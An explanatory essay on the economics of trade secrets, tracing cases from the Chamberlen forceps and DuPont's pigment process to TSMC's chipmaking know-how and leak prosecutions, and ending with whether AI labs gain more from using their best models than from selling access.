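Anyone who saw the forceps for a minute could have described them to a blacksmith. According to stories written down much later, the family brought the forceps into the house in a large gilded box, sent the relatives out of the room and blindfolded the mother. Some of this may be legend, but the family must have done something similar, since they kept the secret for more than a century.

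The forceps brought the Chamberlens royal patients and a wide reputation. No accounts survive, so the best clue to how they valued the secret is an attempt to sell it. In 1670 Hugh Chamberlen offered it to the French obstetrician François Mauriceau, reportedly for 10,000 écus. Mauriceau could not see the instrument before paying, which is Arrow's disclosure problem, so he asked for a demonstration on a woman with a badly deformed pelvis. Chamberlen worked for hours and failed, the woman died, and there was no sale. He later translated Mauriceau's textbook into English and apologised in the preface for not revealing his method, explaining that it was not his to publish because his father and two brothers also lived by it.

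The secret seems to have spread through the profession in the early eighteenth century. Jean Palfyn, a surgeon from Ghent, had shown a rougher instrument of his own in Paris by about 1720. In 1733 the English surgeon Edmund Chapman published a description of forceps and wrote that the leading men in the field already knew of them. In 1813 a set of the family's instruments was found under the floor of their former house in Essex.

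### Premarin, and how careful an owner has to be

The American company Wyeth made the active ingredient in Premarin, a hormone drug for menopause symptoms, by extracting oestrogens from pregnant mares' urine at a plant in Brandon, Manitoba. The drug had been on the market since 1942, its early patents had expired, and any pharmacist could supply a sample. Even so, nobody had legitimately reproduced the Brandon process. Gross US sales rose from over $500 million in 1992 to over $2 billion in 2001, according to the court findings in *Permanent Injunction* by Faegre Drinker, the law firm that represented Wyeth.

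Those figures are sales, not profits, and secrecy doesn't account for all of them. In 1997 the US drug regulator refused to approve synthetic copies of Premarin because nobody had fully identified the drug's active ingredients. A rival therefore had to make the natural mixture, which meant matching Wyeth's extraction.

David Saveraid, who had worked mostly in agricultural sales and had no experience in chemistry, tried to do this. His company, Natural Biologics, said it had worked from expired patents, scientific papers and the Brandon plant's waste records, which list the names and volumes of the chemicals used there. But in *Wyeth v. Natural Biologics, Inc*, the appeal judge Heaney (2005) wrote that Saveraid began talking to Douglas Irvine, a former Wyeth chemist, in October 1994, and that within a year the company was producing the same material as Premarin. Saveraid later tried to hide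 the contact, and the trial judge found that Natural Biologics had destroyed evidence and given false testimony.

Natural Biologics replied that Wyeth had been too careless for its process to count as a trade secret. Visitors had toured the plant without signing anything, unmarked documents lay on the factory floor, and two company newsletters had named chemicals used in the extraction. The law requires only reasonable efforts at secrecy, so Wyeth could qualify even though its precautions look lax next to Bessemer's locked rooms. The courts thought its training, document control and limits on access were enough, especially since the secret had not leaked repeatedly before.

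In 2003 the trial judge barred Natural Biologics from using the process and ordered it to suspend its research and destroy its oestrogen, according to the Albert Lea Tribune's *Appeals court upholds lower court ruling against local company*. The company argued that the ban should last only as long as an honest competitor would need to develop the process. The judge made it permanent, partly because no honest competitor had developed the process in decades and partly because she did not trust the company to obey a narrower order. Heaney and his colleagues on the appeals court upheld her ruling.

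The Brandon process was still secret, but by then Wyeth had a bigger problem with falling demand. In 2002 a large US trial linked combined hormone therapy to breast cancer and heart disease, and sales of the whole class of drugs fell sharply.

### DuPont's white pigment

Titanium dioxide is the white pigment in paint and in the filling of Oreo biscuits. The American chemical company DuPont has made it with a chloride process since the 1940s. Owens (2017), in *United States v. Liew*, describes the process as cheaper and cleaner than the older sulphate method and says it makes a better product. DuPont's version was the most competitive, partly because it could use lower-grade ore, and DuPont was still the world's largest producer when Owens wrote.

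DuPont was willing to sell the process at a price. In 1967 it agreed to build a plant in Ashtabula, Ohio, for the paint maker Sherwin-Williams, which promised to keep the technology confidential for fifteen years. The plant used only high-grade ore. When the Chinese government wanted a licence in the early 1990s, DuPont asked for $75 million, and the government chose a Soviet method instead.

Walter Liew, an engineer in California, set out to supply the technology that DuPont had priced so high. In 1997 he met two retired DuPont engineers, Robert Maegerle and Tim Spitler, and later hired both as consultants. Both had certified when they retired that they had returned all confidential papers. Liew's companies signed contracts with the Pangang Group, a Chinese company, for $6.18 million in 2005 and $17.8 million in 2009, which together came to less than a third of DuPont's licence fee. Pangang's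 outside reviewers concluded in 2009 that the technology had come from DuPont's plant at Edgemoor, Delaware.

Maegerle received $370,000 over about seven years. DuPont put the cost of developing the stolen secrets at hundreds of millions of dollars, but said it could not calculate the exact figure. It couldn't show lost profits either, because no one had yet used the technology. The trial court instead based Liew's sentence on his gain, which it put at $22.5 million to $28 million. An insider may sell a secret for far less than it is worth, a danger Bessemer saw when he put his in-laws on high salaries.

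Documents alone may not have been enough to run a plant. According to Liew's notes of his talks with Spitler, a factory would fail without people experienced in starting and maintaining it, even "with stolen prints". That experience is tacit knowledge, which Liew was trying to buy along with the drawings. Maegerle said he knew only one half of the process.

In 2009, four years after Liew's first contract with Pangang, DuPont first heard that his company might be using its information. An anonymous letter in 2010 prompted it to investigate. A jury convicted Liew in 2014, the first jury conviction for economic espionage under a 1996 federal law, according to Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Affirms First Federal Criminal Jury Conviction for Economic Espionage*. He was sentenced to fifteen years in prison. The appeals court upheld the trade-secret convictions but reversed those for obstruction and witness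 tampering, and sent the case back for resentencing and a review of undisclosed FBI notes.

Liew had argued that DuPont gave up its secret with the Ashtabula plant, and that the rest was in patents and textbooks. Owens rejected both arguments because a jury could reasonably treat the later low-grade-ore technology as a separate secret, and a new combination of known steps can be a trade secret even if every step is public. DuPont had better technology by the time others had its older technology.

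### Photographs from the air

Another DuPont case tested how far a rival may go to learn a secret without stealing documents or bribing staff. In March 1969 two photographers in Beaumont, Texas, flew over a methanol plant that DuPont was building and took sixteen pictures for a client they refused to name. The plant had no roof yet, and DuPont said an expert could work out its secret process from the exposed equipment.

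In *DuPont v. Christopher*, a federal appeals court ruled in 1970 that DuPont could sue the photographers even though they had not trespassed, broken a promise or flown illegally. The court said a rival may not avoid the work of research or reverse engineering by taking a process from someone who is making reasonable efforts to hide it. A temporary roof over the whole site would have been a huge expense to prevent what the court called "a school boy's trick". Lawyers at Crowell & Moring draw a similar lesson from a 2011 case involving Rolls-Royce, in which the possibility of reverse engineering did not excuse someone who had obtained the secret improperly.

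On this reasoning, how much a firm must do to protect a secret depends on what the protection would cost. The rule leaves some awkward cases. For example, Natural Biologics could probably have lawfully used the Brandon plant's waste records, although they revealed more about the process than most photographs would.

### What firms told researchers

Richard Levin and three colleagues published the best-known early survey in 1987. They asked 650 American research managers in 130 lines of business to rate ways of protecting an innovation from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh (2000) reported a similar 1994 survey of 1,478 industrial laboratories, in which each laboratory gave the share of its innovations that each method had protected.

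| Method | Levin, products | Levin, processes | Cohen, products | Cohen, processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 4.33 | 3.52 | 35% | 23% |
| Secrecy | 3.57 | 4.31 | 51% | 51% |
| Lead time | 5.41 | 5.11 | 53% | 38% |
| Sales and service | 5.59 | 4.55 | 43% | 31% |

For processes, managers in both surveys rated secrecy above patents, as Bessemer's reasoning would suggest. For products, managers in Levin's survey rated secrecy lowest, but by 1994 it was rated almost as highly as lead time. Different questions and samples may explain part of that change, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a rise from last place to near the top. The rise is also odd because a product on sale is difficult to hide. Firms may have been counting the period before launch, when they can still keep a product secret to protect their lead time.

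The closest recent equivalent is a 2023 study by Filippo Mezzanotti and Timothy Simcoe, who used a nationally representative US government survey for 2008 to 2015. Firms again considered patents less important than trade secrets. But the few firms that patent account for the overwhelming share of research spending, so a count of firms understates the importance of patents. Because firms answered for the company as a whole, the survey also can't show whether the old gap between products and processes remains.

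All these surveys record managers' opinions, not profits. A manager may also call secrecy effective only because he hasn't noticed a leak, just as DuPont hadn't noticed its own in 2008.

Edwin Mansfield (1985) asked 100 American firms in 13 industries how quickly rivals learned about their new technology. Rivals usually heard of a decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months. Details of how a new product or process worked generally leaked within about a year, with processes leaking slightly more slowly than products. The information spread mostly through ordinary routes, such as suppliers, customers, staff who changed jobs, and conversations between engineers.

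### The secrets that left no story

Mansfield's figure of one year is hard to reconcile with the 35 years that Bessemer kept his secret, or the six decades that the Brandon process stayed secret. If every secret had an even chance of leaking each year, about a thousand out of a million would last ten years and only one would last twenty. Famous secrets have lasted too long for a single leak rate to explain, so some kinds of secret must leak far more slowly than others.

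Mansfield also measured only whether rivals knew how a process worked. A rival with that knowledge may still be years from running the process, as Liew found with his drawings.

The famous cases are a badly skewed sample. Firms that lost a secret early seldom write about it, and firms that have never lost one have good reason to say nothing. We know about bronze powder because Bessemer chose to tell the story. The two American processes became public because someone took them and the owners went to court, which happens mainly with secrets valuable enough to steal. A reliable estimate of how long secrets last would need a list of secret processes drawn up at the start and followed for decades, and nobody has one. Mansfield came closest by asking ordinary firms about their technology in general, so his figures are a better guide to the typical secret. The four cases here show roughly how long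 an exceptional one can last.

### Why some secrets last

All four owners sold a product or service that did not reveal how it was made or performed. Bessemer and the Chamberlens also told very few people, and relied on relatives who shared in the income. A family can't run a modern chemical plant, so Wyeth and DuPont had to tell many more people. But most employees need to know only part of a large process, and a thief who gets one part may not be able to use it. In that respect the forceps were the most vulnerable of the four secrets, because a single glimpse revealed everything. Renaissance's trading system is more like the chemical processes, since a departing employee can't take all of it with him.

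Steady demand also helped these manufacturers. People wanted white paint and gold lettering for decades, and the makers could improve their methods without changing the product much. A trading firm lacks that stability, because the pattern it exploits can vanish even if nobody steals its method. The manufacturers' rivals could also stay in business by making bronze powder by hand or titanium dioxide by the sulphate process, so they may have felt less pressure to find the better method than if they had been shut out completely.

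### What the public lost

Bessemer thought his own secret had been bad for the public. He argued that under a patent anyone could have made the powder after fourteen years, whereas secrecy kept prices very high for 21 years longer. It also kept outsiders from improving his machines or using them in other trades. His steel process supports the point about outsiders. His licensees were no help when it failed, but the inventors Sidney Thomas and Percy Gilchrist later solved the phosphorus problem, which they could hardly have done if he had kept the process hidden. His comparison with a patent is less convincing, because by his own account a patent on the powder would have been worthless. Without secrecy he might never have built the works, and the public would have gone on buying from Nuremberg.

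Keeping gold paint expensive did little harm, but forceps could have saved lives, and the Chamberlens kept them from every other practitioner for more than a century. Nobody counted the resulting deaths, but we can estimate them roughly. England had about 5 million people in the seventeenth century and perhaps 150,000 births a year. If wider use of forceps had saved one child in every thousand births, secrecy led to about 150 deaths a year, or 15,000 over a century. The true figure could be much lower, because most women gave birth with a midwife and no surgeon, and an unskilled man with forceps could injure both mother and child. If forceps had reached only a tenth of the births where they were needed, the total would be 1,500.

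The Chamberlens earned their living from their secret method, and no one was offering to pay them to publish it. If Hugh Chamberlen really asked for 10,000 écus in 1670, a king could easily have afforded the price. On the higher estimate, publishing the method in 1670 instead of 1733 would have saved more than 9,000 children in England alone, which works out to about one écu per child.

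## How do chipmakers sell chips and keep the recipe?

Bessemer needed only his wife's three brothers to run his secret process. A leading chipmaker needs thousands of engineers to run a factory, buys its machines from suppliers who also serve its rivals, and sells a product that anyone can cut open. Chipmakers still keep their most profitable knowledge secret, because it consists mostly of thousands of small decisions about how to run the machines.

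### A recipe with a thousand steps

A chip factory starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon 30 centimetres across, and builds many copies of a chip on it at once. Machines lay down a film, project a pattern onto it with light, etch away the unwanted parts and clean the surface. They repeat this for dozens of layers, which takes about three months and more than a thousand steps. At each step engineers have to choose settings such as temperature, pressure, gas mixture and time.

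Very small failure rates add up over that many steps. If each of 1,000 steps works 99.9 per cent of the time, only 37 per cent of the chips survive all of them. If each step works 99.99 per cent of the time, 90 per cent survive.

Engineers also have to change the settings as machines wear and materials vary, so finding faults is much of the skill. Suppose the failed chips on a batch of wafers form a ring near the edge. The cause could be uneven gas flow in an etching machine, a worn clamp or a worn polishing pad. An engineer checks which machines processed the bad wafers but not the good ones, changes one setting, and waits weeks for the next batch. Someone who has seen the same ring before may find the cause in a day.

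### What yield is worth

Engineers call the share of chips that work the yield. The simplest way to estimate it assumes that defects land on the wafer at random. If a wafer has *D* defects per square centimetre, a chip of area *A* has *A* × *D* defects on average, and the chance that it has none is

yield = e^(−*A* × *D*)

Suppose a wafer costs $20,000 to process, however many of its chips work. It has room for about 640 chips of 1 square centimetre each, or 90 chips of 6 square centimetres each.

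| Defects per cm² | Small chip: yield | Small chip: cost per good chip | Large chip: yield | Large chip: cost per good chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 67% | $47 | 9% | $2,450 |
| 0.2 | 82% | $38 | 30% | $738 |
| 0.1 | 90% | $35 | 55% | $405 |

Halving the defect density from 0.4 to 0.2 cuts the cost of a working small chip by 18 per cent and of a working large chip by 70 per cent. The next halving has a smaller effect on both, but it still cuts the cost of the large chip by 45 per cent. A lead in yield therefore matters most to customers who want very large chips, and to everyone in the first months of a new process, when defects are common.

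The formula is too pessimistic about large chips. Real defects tend to cluster, so they spoil fewer chips than the same number scattered evenly would. Designers also include spare circuits so that a chip with one bad part can still be sold. The formula also leaves out faults that aren't random, such as a pattern that prints badly on every chip.

### Why the same machines give different yields

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, buys its machines from other companies. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the finest patterns, and it also sells them to Samsung and Intel. If the machines were TSMC's edge, all three chipmakers would have about the same yield.

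In June 2022 Samsung announced that it had begun production of 3-nanometre chips, six months before TSMC. Press reports put its yields well below TSMC's, and most of the large customers stayed with TSMC. (The nanometre labels are names for generations of technology and no longer measure any part of the chip.)

A chipmaking machine can run at many settings, and the right ones depend on the steps before and after it. If one machine leaves a slightly thicker film, the next has to etch for slightly longer, which may damage the layer underneath. Two machines of the same model also behave a little differently. A rival that copied TSMC's settings would therefore still have to adjust them to its own machines and sequence of steps.

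Even a firm that owns the recipe has trouble moving it from one factory to another. In the 1990s Intel adopted a policy called Copy Exactly, under which a new factory reproduces the equipment and methods of the one where Intel developed the process, whether or not anyone can explain why a particular detail matters. Intel did this even though it had every document and could send the engineers who wrote them. A thief, who usually has only some of the documents and at best one or two of the engineers, would have more trouble.

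### Why the largest producer learns most

A factory learns what works by comparing wafers. To be reasonably sure that a new setting has raised the yield from 80 to 81 per cent, an engineer needs to test about 25,000 chips made with each setting, or about 80 wafers of the small chip in total. Detecting a half-point improvement takes four times as many. A factory that processes 100,000 wafers a month can run dozens of these comparisons at once with little effect on its output, but one that processes 5,000 can't. In practice both need more wafers than this, because chips on the same wafer tend to share the same faults.

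The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow measured this kind of learning in memory chips made between 1974 and 1992. Each time a firm doubled the total number of chips it had made, its cost per chip fell by about 20 per cent. Firms also learned from each other, but a firm learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from another firm making one.

These two numbers give a rough idea of what a large lead is worth. Suppose one firm has made twelve times as many chips as its only rival. If neither learned anything from the other, the leader's costs would be 55 per cent lower than its rival's. If each learns a third as much from the other's chips as from its own, the gap shrinks to 25 per cent, because the follower has many more of the other firm's chips to learn from. Secrecy is therefore worth a lot to the leader even if it only slows the rate at which its rival learns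 from it.

Irwin and Klenow also found that little of this learning carried over from one generation of memory chip to the next. Their data are old and cover only memory, but Intel's later history with other chips fits the finding. Intel led the industry for decades, then fell several years behind schedule with its 10-nanometre process, and TSMC passed it in about 2018. With each new generation, the leader can fail and followers can overtake it.

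### Making other firms' chips

TSMC is a foundry, meaning it makes chips designed by other companies and sells none of its own. Under a confidentiality agreement, TSMC first gives the customer design rules and computer models that describe what the factory can make and how its transistors will behave. The customer designs a chip within those rules, sends TSMC the file, and gets finished wafers some months later. The customer can measure how many of the chips work but never needs to know how TSMC made them.

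This arrangement avoids Arrow's disclosure problem because customers can judge the process by testing the chips as thoroughly as they like, without learning how to make them.

Customers usually pay by the wafer, so TSMC can charge more for a wafer that yields more good chips. Take the large chip again, and suppose a rival foundry has 0.2 defects per square centimetre and charges $15,000 a wafer, or $553 per good chip. If TSMC has 0.1 defects, its customers get 49 good chips from a wafer instead of 27, and TSMC could charge up to $27,300 before the rival became cheaper. The extra $12,300 is the rent on its knowledge. TSMC may not charge all of it, since customers who feel overcharged have a reason to help a competitor improve.

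In practice the rent seems to be very high. In the third quarter of 2026 TSMC's revenue was $46.72 billion and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 66.4 per cent, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. After research, overheads and tax, it kept 51 per cent of revenue as net profit. Some of that profit must come from the shortage of advanced chips during the AI boom rather than from the secret, though the shortage would end sooner if more firms could make the chips.

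TSMC had a record 72.5 per cent of the foundry market by revenue in the second quarter, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9 per cent and the Chinese foundry SMIC third with 5.4 per cent. These shares reflect TSMC's prices as well as its output, and they exclude the chips that Intel and Samsung make for their own products.

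### The newest process

TSMC began mass-producing chips with its 2-nanometre process at the end of 2025, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán impone penas de hasta 10 años de cárcel* (2026). The process brought in 3 per cent of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8 per cent, or about $3.7 billion, in the third. The older 3- and 5-nanometre processes still earned far more, at 33 and 28 per cent, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026).

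A new process is expensive at first. TSMC's gross margin fell by 1.3 percentage points in the third quarter, which the company blamed mainly on the early costs of 2-nanometre production. If those costs were the only cause, the figures for the two quarters imply a gross margin of about 42 per cent on 2-nanometre wafers and 68 per cent on everything else. This estimate is crude, but it suggests how much TSMC expects to gain as the yield improves and the new factories fill up.

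The successor, A14, is due to enter trial production in 2027 and mass production in 2028, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026). So anyone who stole the 2-nanometre process in 2025 had about three years to put it to use before TSMC's best customers began moving to A14. Building and equipping a new chip factory alone usually takes two or three years.

### What a finished chip gives away

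A rival can legally buy a phone, take out the chip, slice it and examine it under an electron microscope. This shows the shapes of the transistors and can reveal what they're made of. The rival then knows what to aim for but still has to work out how to make it, as Bessemer did with the German bronze flakes.

A recent patent case also relied on what outsiders can learn from a finished chip. Marlin Semiconductor, an Irish company, had bought more than 800 patents and applications from UMC, another Taiwanese foundry. In 2025 it asked the US trade authorities to ban imports of TSMC's chips from the 7-nanometre to the 2-nanometre generation. The patent attorney Vincent Chen (2026), in *聯電的專利，為何回頭咬了台積電？*, points out that Marlin chose five patents whose use it could check on a cross-section of a finished chip. Proving what TSMC did inside its factories would have been much harder. The parties settled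 on 24 June 2026, just before the judge was due to give an initial ruling, and according to Chen they kept the terms secret.

Chipmakers therefore tend to patent features that others could see under a microscope anyway and keep the manufacturing process secret. When the process leaks, it leaks through people who know it.

### SMIC and the first lawsuits

Richard Chang ran a Taiwanese foundry that TSMC bought in 2000. He then founded SMIC in Shanghai and hired more than a hundred people from TSMC. TSMC sued in California in December 2003, alleging that SMIC had infringed its patents and had asked some of those people to bring secrets with them. In January 2005 SMIC agreed to pay $175 million over six years.

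TSMC sued again in August 2006, saying that SMIC had broken the agreement and was still using TSMC's secrets. A California jury found against SMIC in early November 2009. The two companies settled within a week, and Chang resigned. SMIC agreed to pay a further $200 million and to give TSMC about 8 per cent of its shares, with a right to buy 2 per cent more. The new deal cancelled the last $40 million due under the old one, so SMIC's cash payments totalled about $335 million.

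SMIC probably gained from what its recruits knew and brought with them. It went from an empty site to nearly $1 billion of revenue in 2004, which would have been hard with beginners. If the secrets saved it even a year, $335 million spread over a decade was not a bad price. SMIC had acquired a working process, but it lost money every year from 2005 to 2009, so its costs and prices were nothing like TSMC's. The disputed secrets also concerned process generations that TSMC was already leaving behind.

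SMIC's market share has stayed between 5 and 6 per cent since 2023, according to UDN's *中芯進逼三星搶當晶圓二哥 全球排名恐將洗牌* (2026), although its revenue has doubled. Its recent position is a poor measure of what it learned in the early 2000s, because export controls have kept it from buying ASML's most advanced machines.

### Liang Mong-song

Liang Mong-song's career is the best evidence of how much know-how a single engineer can take to a rival. He spent 17 years at TSMC, became a senior research director, and left in February 2009. During his two-year non-compete agreement, he taught at a South Korean university with close ties to Samsung. He formally joined Samsung in July 2011, after the agreement expired.

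TSMC sued him later that year. It gave the court an analysis of Samsung's chips and argued that each generation looked more like TSMC's own. This is weak evidence of theft, since Samsung could have cut open TSMC's chips and copied the shapes. The Taiwanese courts still barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of 2015, well beyond the term he had agreed to. Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld the order in August 2015, four months before it expired.

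Samsung had already begun mass production of 14-nanometre chips in early 2015, some months ahead of TSMC's equivalent, and had won part of the order for that year's iPhone processor. Nobody outside Samsung can tell how much Liang contributed to this. Samsung had thousands of other engineers and had worked on the same type of transistor with IBM. But Liang was an expert on that type of transistor, and the timing is consistent with his having helped.

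The advantage lasted about one generation. Apple gave TSMC the whole of the next year's order, and Samsung's share of the foundry market fell from 12.4 per cent in early 2023 to 5.9 per cent in mid-2026. Liang knew how to solve the problems of the generation he had worked on, but he could not bring TSMC's factories, his colleagues there or the flow of new production data, which would have helped with later generations.

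In October 2017 Liang moved again, this time to SMIC as joint chief executive. SMIC was making 14-nanometre chips in quantity by the end of 2019, and by 2022 analysts had found 7-nanometre-class chips that it had made without ASML's best machines. Liang's many colleagues and heavy spending by the Chinese government may also have helped, but he had now joined two quite different firms, and both then progressed faster than most observers expected. SMIC had not made similar progress in the years after it took TSMC's documents, which suggests that a rival gains more from hiring a person with the right experience than from obtaining documents.

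### Tokyo Electron and the 2-nanometre files

The most serious known theft of documents from TSMC involved a supplier, Tokyo Electron, which is Japan's largest maker of chipmaking equipment. According to ifeng's *台积电泄密案新进展* (2026), Chen Li-ming was an engineer in a TSMC yield department before he took a marketing job at Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese unit. From mid-2023 he got former colleagues to log in to TSMC's systems remotely, and he and the colleagues used phones to photograph a dozen or so secret documents on the screens.

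TSMC noticed irregularities and reported the theft on 8 July 2025, about two years after it began and a few months before mass production of 2-nanometre chips started. Prosecutors used the National Security Act, which has specially protected Taiwan's most advanced chip processes since 2022. On 27 April 2026 a court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and three others who had worked at TSMC to between two and six years. Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the last appeals of Chen and one of the others on 30 July, as Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* reported. An employee of the Taiwanese unit was still appealing against a suspended sentence for destroying evidence.

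The court also ordered the unit to pay NT$100 million (about $3 million) to TSMC and NT$50 million to the state. TSMC currently takes in $3 million about every nine minutes, so the prison terms are the main deterrent.

The files included information about the machines that etch 2-nanometre chips, according to Kommersant's *Суд Тайваня вынес приговоры по делу о выдаче Tokyo Electron наработок TSMC*, and Tokyo Electron could have used it to tune its own equipment and win more orders from TSMC. The firm had no use for a recipe for whole chips. It already knew how to build etching machines, so it had most of the tacit knowledge it needed and lacked only a precise account of what TSMC wanted. A few photographs could be more useful to an equipment maker like this than to a rival chipmaker, who would have had to fit them into a thousand other steps.

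It is unknown whether Tokyo Electron gained anything. Investigators found TSMC's secrets still in the unit's cloud storage, so the files had got beyond Chen's phone. Nobody has reported that they led to a better machine or an order, and Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that they had reached anyone else. TSMC has kept buying from Tokyo Electron, and in June 2026 TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told shareholders that the two still worked well together, according to DIGITIMES's *日本熊本二廠2028年投產目標不變 魏哲家強調TEL仍是台積電優秀供應商* (2026). TSMC needs the machines, and it can't keep a supplier's engineers entirely out of the factories where they install and repair them.

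In a second criminal case, in July 2026, prosecutors charged another former TSMC employee, a deputy manager also surnamed Chen, with copying 21 documents. He had no factory. They say he planned to set up a chip company in China and wanted the documents to prove his expertise to investors and technical experts, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan charges ex-TSMC employee over attempted tech leak to China*. To get the technology itself, he and his partner allegedly meant to recruit Taiwanese engineers to take jobs in Taiwan's chip industry and pass on what they learned. Evidently they didn't think the documents were enough to make chips. TSMC caught him before the company got going, and the charges have not been proved.

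### Lo Wei-jen's return to Intel

Lo Wei-jen is by far the most senior person TSMC has accused. Tom's Hardware's *Intel fully backs its controversial new hire* notes that he worked at Intel for 18 years before joining TSMC in 2004. TSMC therefore once gained from his training at Intel, as it now fears Intel will gain from his training at TSMC. As a senior vice president at TSMC, he helped bring the 5-, 3- and 2-nanometre processes into mass production. He retired from TSMC in July 2025 and was an executive vice president at Intel by the autumn.

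TSMC sued him on 25 November 2025. It accused him of breaking a non-compete agreement and of looking at secret information about the 2-nanometre and A14 processes before he retired, according to TechNode's *TSMC ex-executive accused of leaking trade secrets after joining Intel* (2025). Intel denied receiving any secrets, and its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told staff that the accusations had no substance.

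As usual with non-competes, the first claim is much easier to prove than the second. On the second, TSMC said it had moved Lo in March 2024 to a strategy unit that advises the company and doesn't supervise research, and that he kept asking research staff about advanced processes. That makes his requests look less routine, but it doesn't show that he took anything with him or told Intel what he learned.

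Taiwanese authorities began seizing Lo's shares and property, according to *Taiwan Erases TSMC Executive From ITRI Website After He Joined Intel* (Zafar, 2026). The economics ministry also suspended an honorary title that a state research institute had given him two months before TSMC sued, according to a July report, *羅唯仁涉台積電「營業祕密」 工研院榮譽院士資訊全摘除* (陳 and 陶, 2026). No judgment had been reported by November 2026.

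Intel has shown no clear benefit from Lo's arrival so far. It raised about $23 billion in August 2026 to expand its own foundry business, but in late October it gave a weak forecast, and Tan told analysts he was disappointed with manufacturing shortfalls. The shares fell 28.6 per cent in a day, according to World Journal's *股價暴跌28.6%被追責 英特爾執行長陳立武列被告* (2026). Lo may still have brought something useful. Weak demand for PCs and a shortage of memory chips caused part of the trouble, and one year is too short to change a process that had been in development for years before he came.

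If Lo does help Intel, it will probably be through his judgement. An executive at his level is unlikely to remember the gas pressure in a particular etching step, but he knows which approaches TSMC tried and dropped, how long each problem took to solve and how TSMC organised the people who solved it. Intel could save a lot of money by not repeating TSMC's failures. A court would find it very hard to separate this knowledge from the general experience that Lo is free to use anywhere.

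### Why TSMC rents out its process

TSMC uses its best process to make chips for any customer who can pay and get a place in the queue, but it doesn't share the process itself. This approach falls between keeping the process for chips of its own design, as Medallion's staff kept their best fund for themselves, and licensing it to other factories, both of which TSMC could in principle have done.

Renting suits a chip process because extra users don't make it less valuable. In Kyle's model, a second trader with the same information reduces the traders' total profit, since both move the same price. A second customer at TSMC, by contrast, helps pay for the factory, and its wafers add to the data engineers learn from. If TSMC made only its own chips, it would have far fewer wafers to learn from, and its yield would improve more slowly.

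A company that leaves TSMC keeps only the chips it has already bought, whereas a licensee who stops paying still knows the method. The departing company also has to redesign its next chip for another foundry's rules, which takes many months and a good deal of money.

By renting out its factories, TSMC gives up the profit on the finished product to its customers. It could collect some of that profit by selling its own processors, but customers would then be sending their unreleased designs to a competitor. Samsung and Intel both have this problem when they look for foundry customers. TSMC's promise not to compete is believable largely because breaking it would put most of its revenue at risk.

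Serving everyone also takes a lot of capital. TSMC spent $40.64 billion on factories and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, about a third of its revenue, and is building some 20 new factories. It has to commit this money years before it knows what customers will order. If demand fell, TSMC would still have to pay for the empty factories, even though its secret was as good as ever.

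## Would an AI lab earn more by using its best model than by selling access?

AI labs earn money mostly as TSMC does, by letting customers use the secret without seeing it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, keep their best models private and charge for the answers. Some customers pay a fixed monthly subscription. Many businesses instead buy API access, which lets their software send requests to the model over the internet, and pay by the token, a small unit of text.

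A lab whose model is better than its rivals' models could keep it for its own use instead of selling access, as Renaissance does with its trading system.

### The choice as an inequality

Let *U*₁ be the yearly profit a lab would make from its model as the only user, and *S* its yearly profit from selling access. Let *U*ₙ be what the lab would still make from using the model itself if *n* firms, including the lab, had it. Keeping the model private pays if

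*U*₁ > *S* + *U*ₙ

The last term is easy to forget. A lab that sells access can go on using its own model, so a profitable use inside the lab is not in itself a reason to shut customers out. The lab gains from shutting them out only if their use of the model lowers its own profit. Rearranging the condition makes this clearer:

*U*₁ − *U*ₙ > *S*

The left side is now the value of being the only user.

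Suppose the model produces a trading forecast worth $1 billion a year to a sole user. In Kyle's model, ten users of the same information make about $57.5 million each, so the lab would lose about $942.5 million by selling the forecast to nine others. Those nine would make about $517.5 million between them and wouldn't pay more than that, so the lab should keep the forecast. Now suppose the model finds copper deposits, and there is far more rock to search than any one company can drill. Nine other users might reduce the lab's own profit only from $1 billion to $900 million. Selling would then be better if it brought in more than $100 million.

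A lab's own projects also compete with its customers for computing power. Anthropic earned $1.70 of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. That spending includes the computers that train new models, which bring in nothing until the models go on sale. If half the spending went to serving customers, each dollar spent serving them brought in $3.40. A lab that moves one of those dollars to its own project gives up $3.40 of revenue, so the project should be worth at least as much.

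Labs have to book much of their new computing power years in advance, before they know how much customers will use, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains.

### What the labs and the trading firms earn

Anthropic's figures are more reliable than the other lab's because it had to publish accounts before listing on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.96 billion, or $68 billion at a yearly rate. Anthropic also reported a "run rate" of $81 billion at the end of October. It calculates this by scaling up the latest 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions to a full year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), and no outside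 party has verified the figure.

OpenAI has not published accounts, but a person familiar with its finances put third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, nearly 50 per cent more than in the second quarter (*OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, The Straits Times, 2026). The same report warns that the two labs have calculated revenue differently in the past. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Mills, 2026) earlier relied on unnamed sources for its figure, while PYMNTS puts the yearly rate near $50 billion. The lower figure fits the quarterly revenue better, because steady growth of 50 per cent over the quarter would put September's revenue at about $3.8 billion, or $46 billion at a yearly rate.

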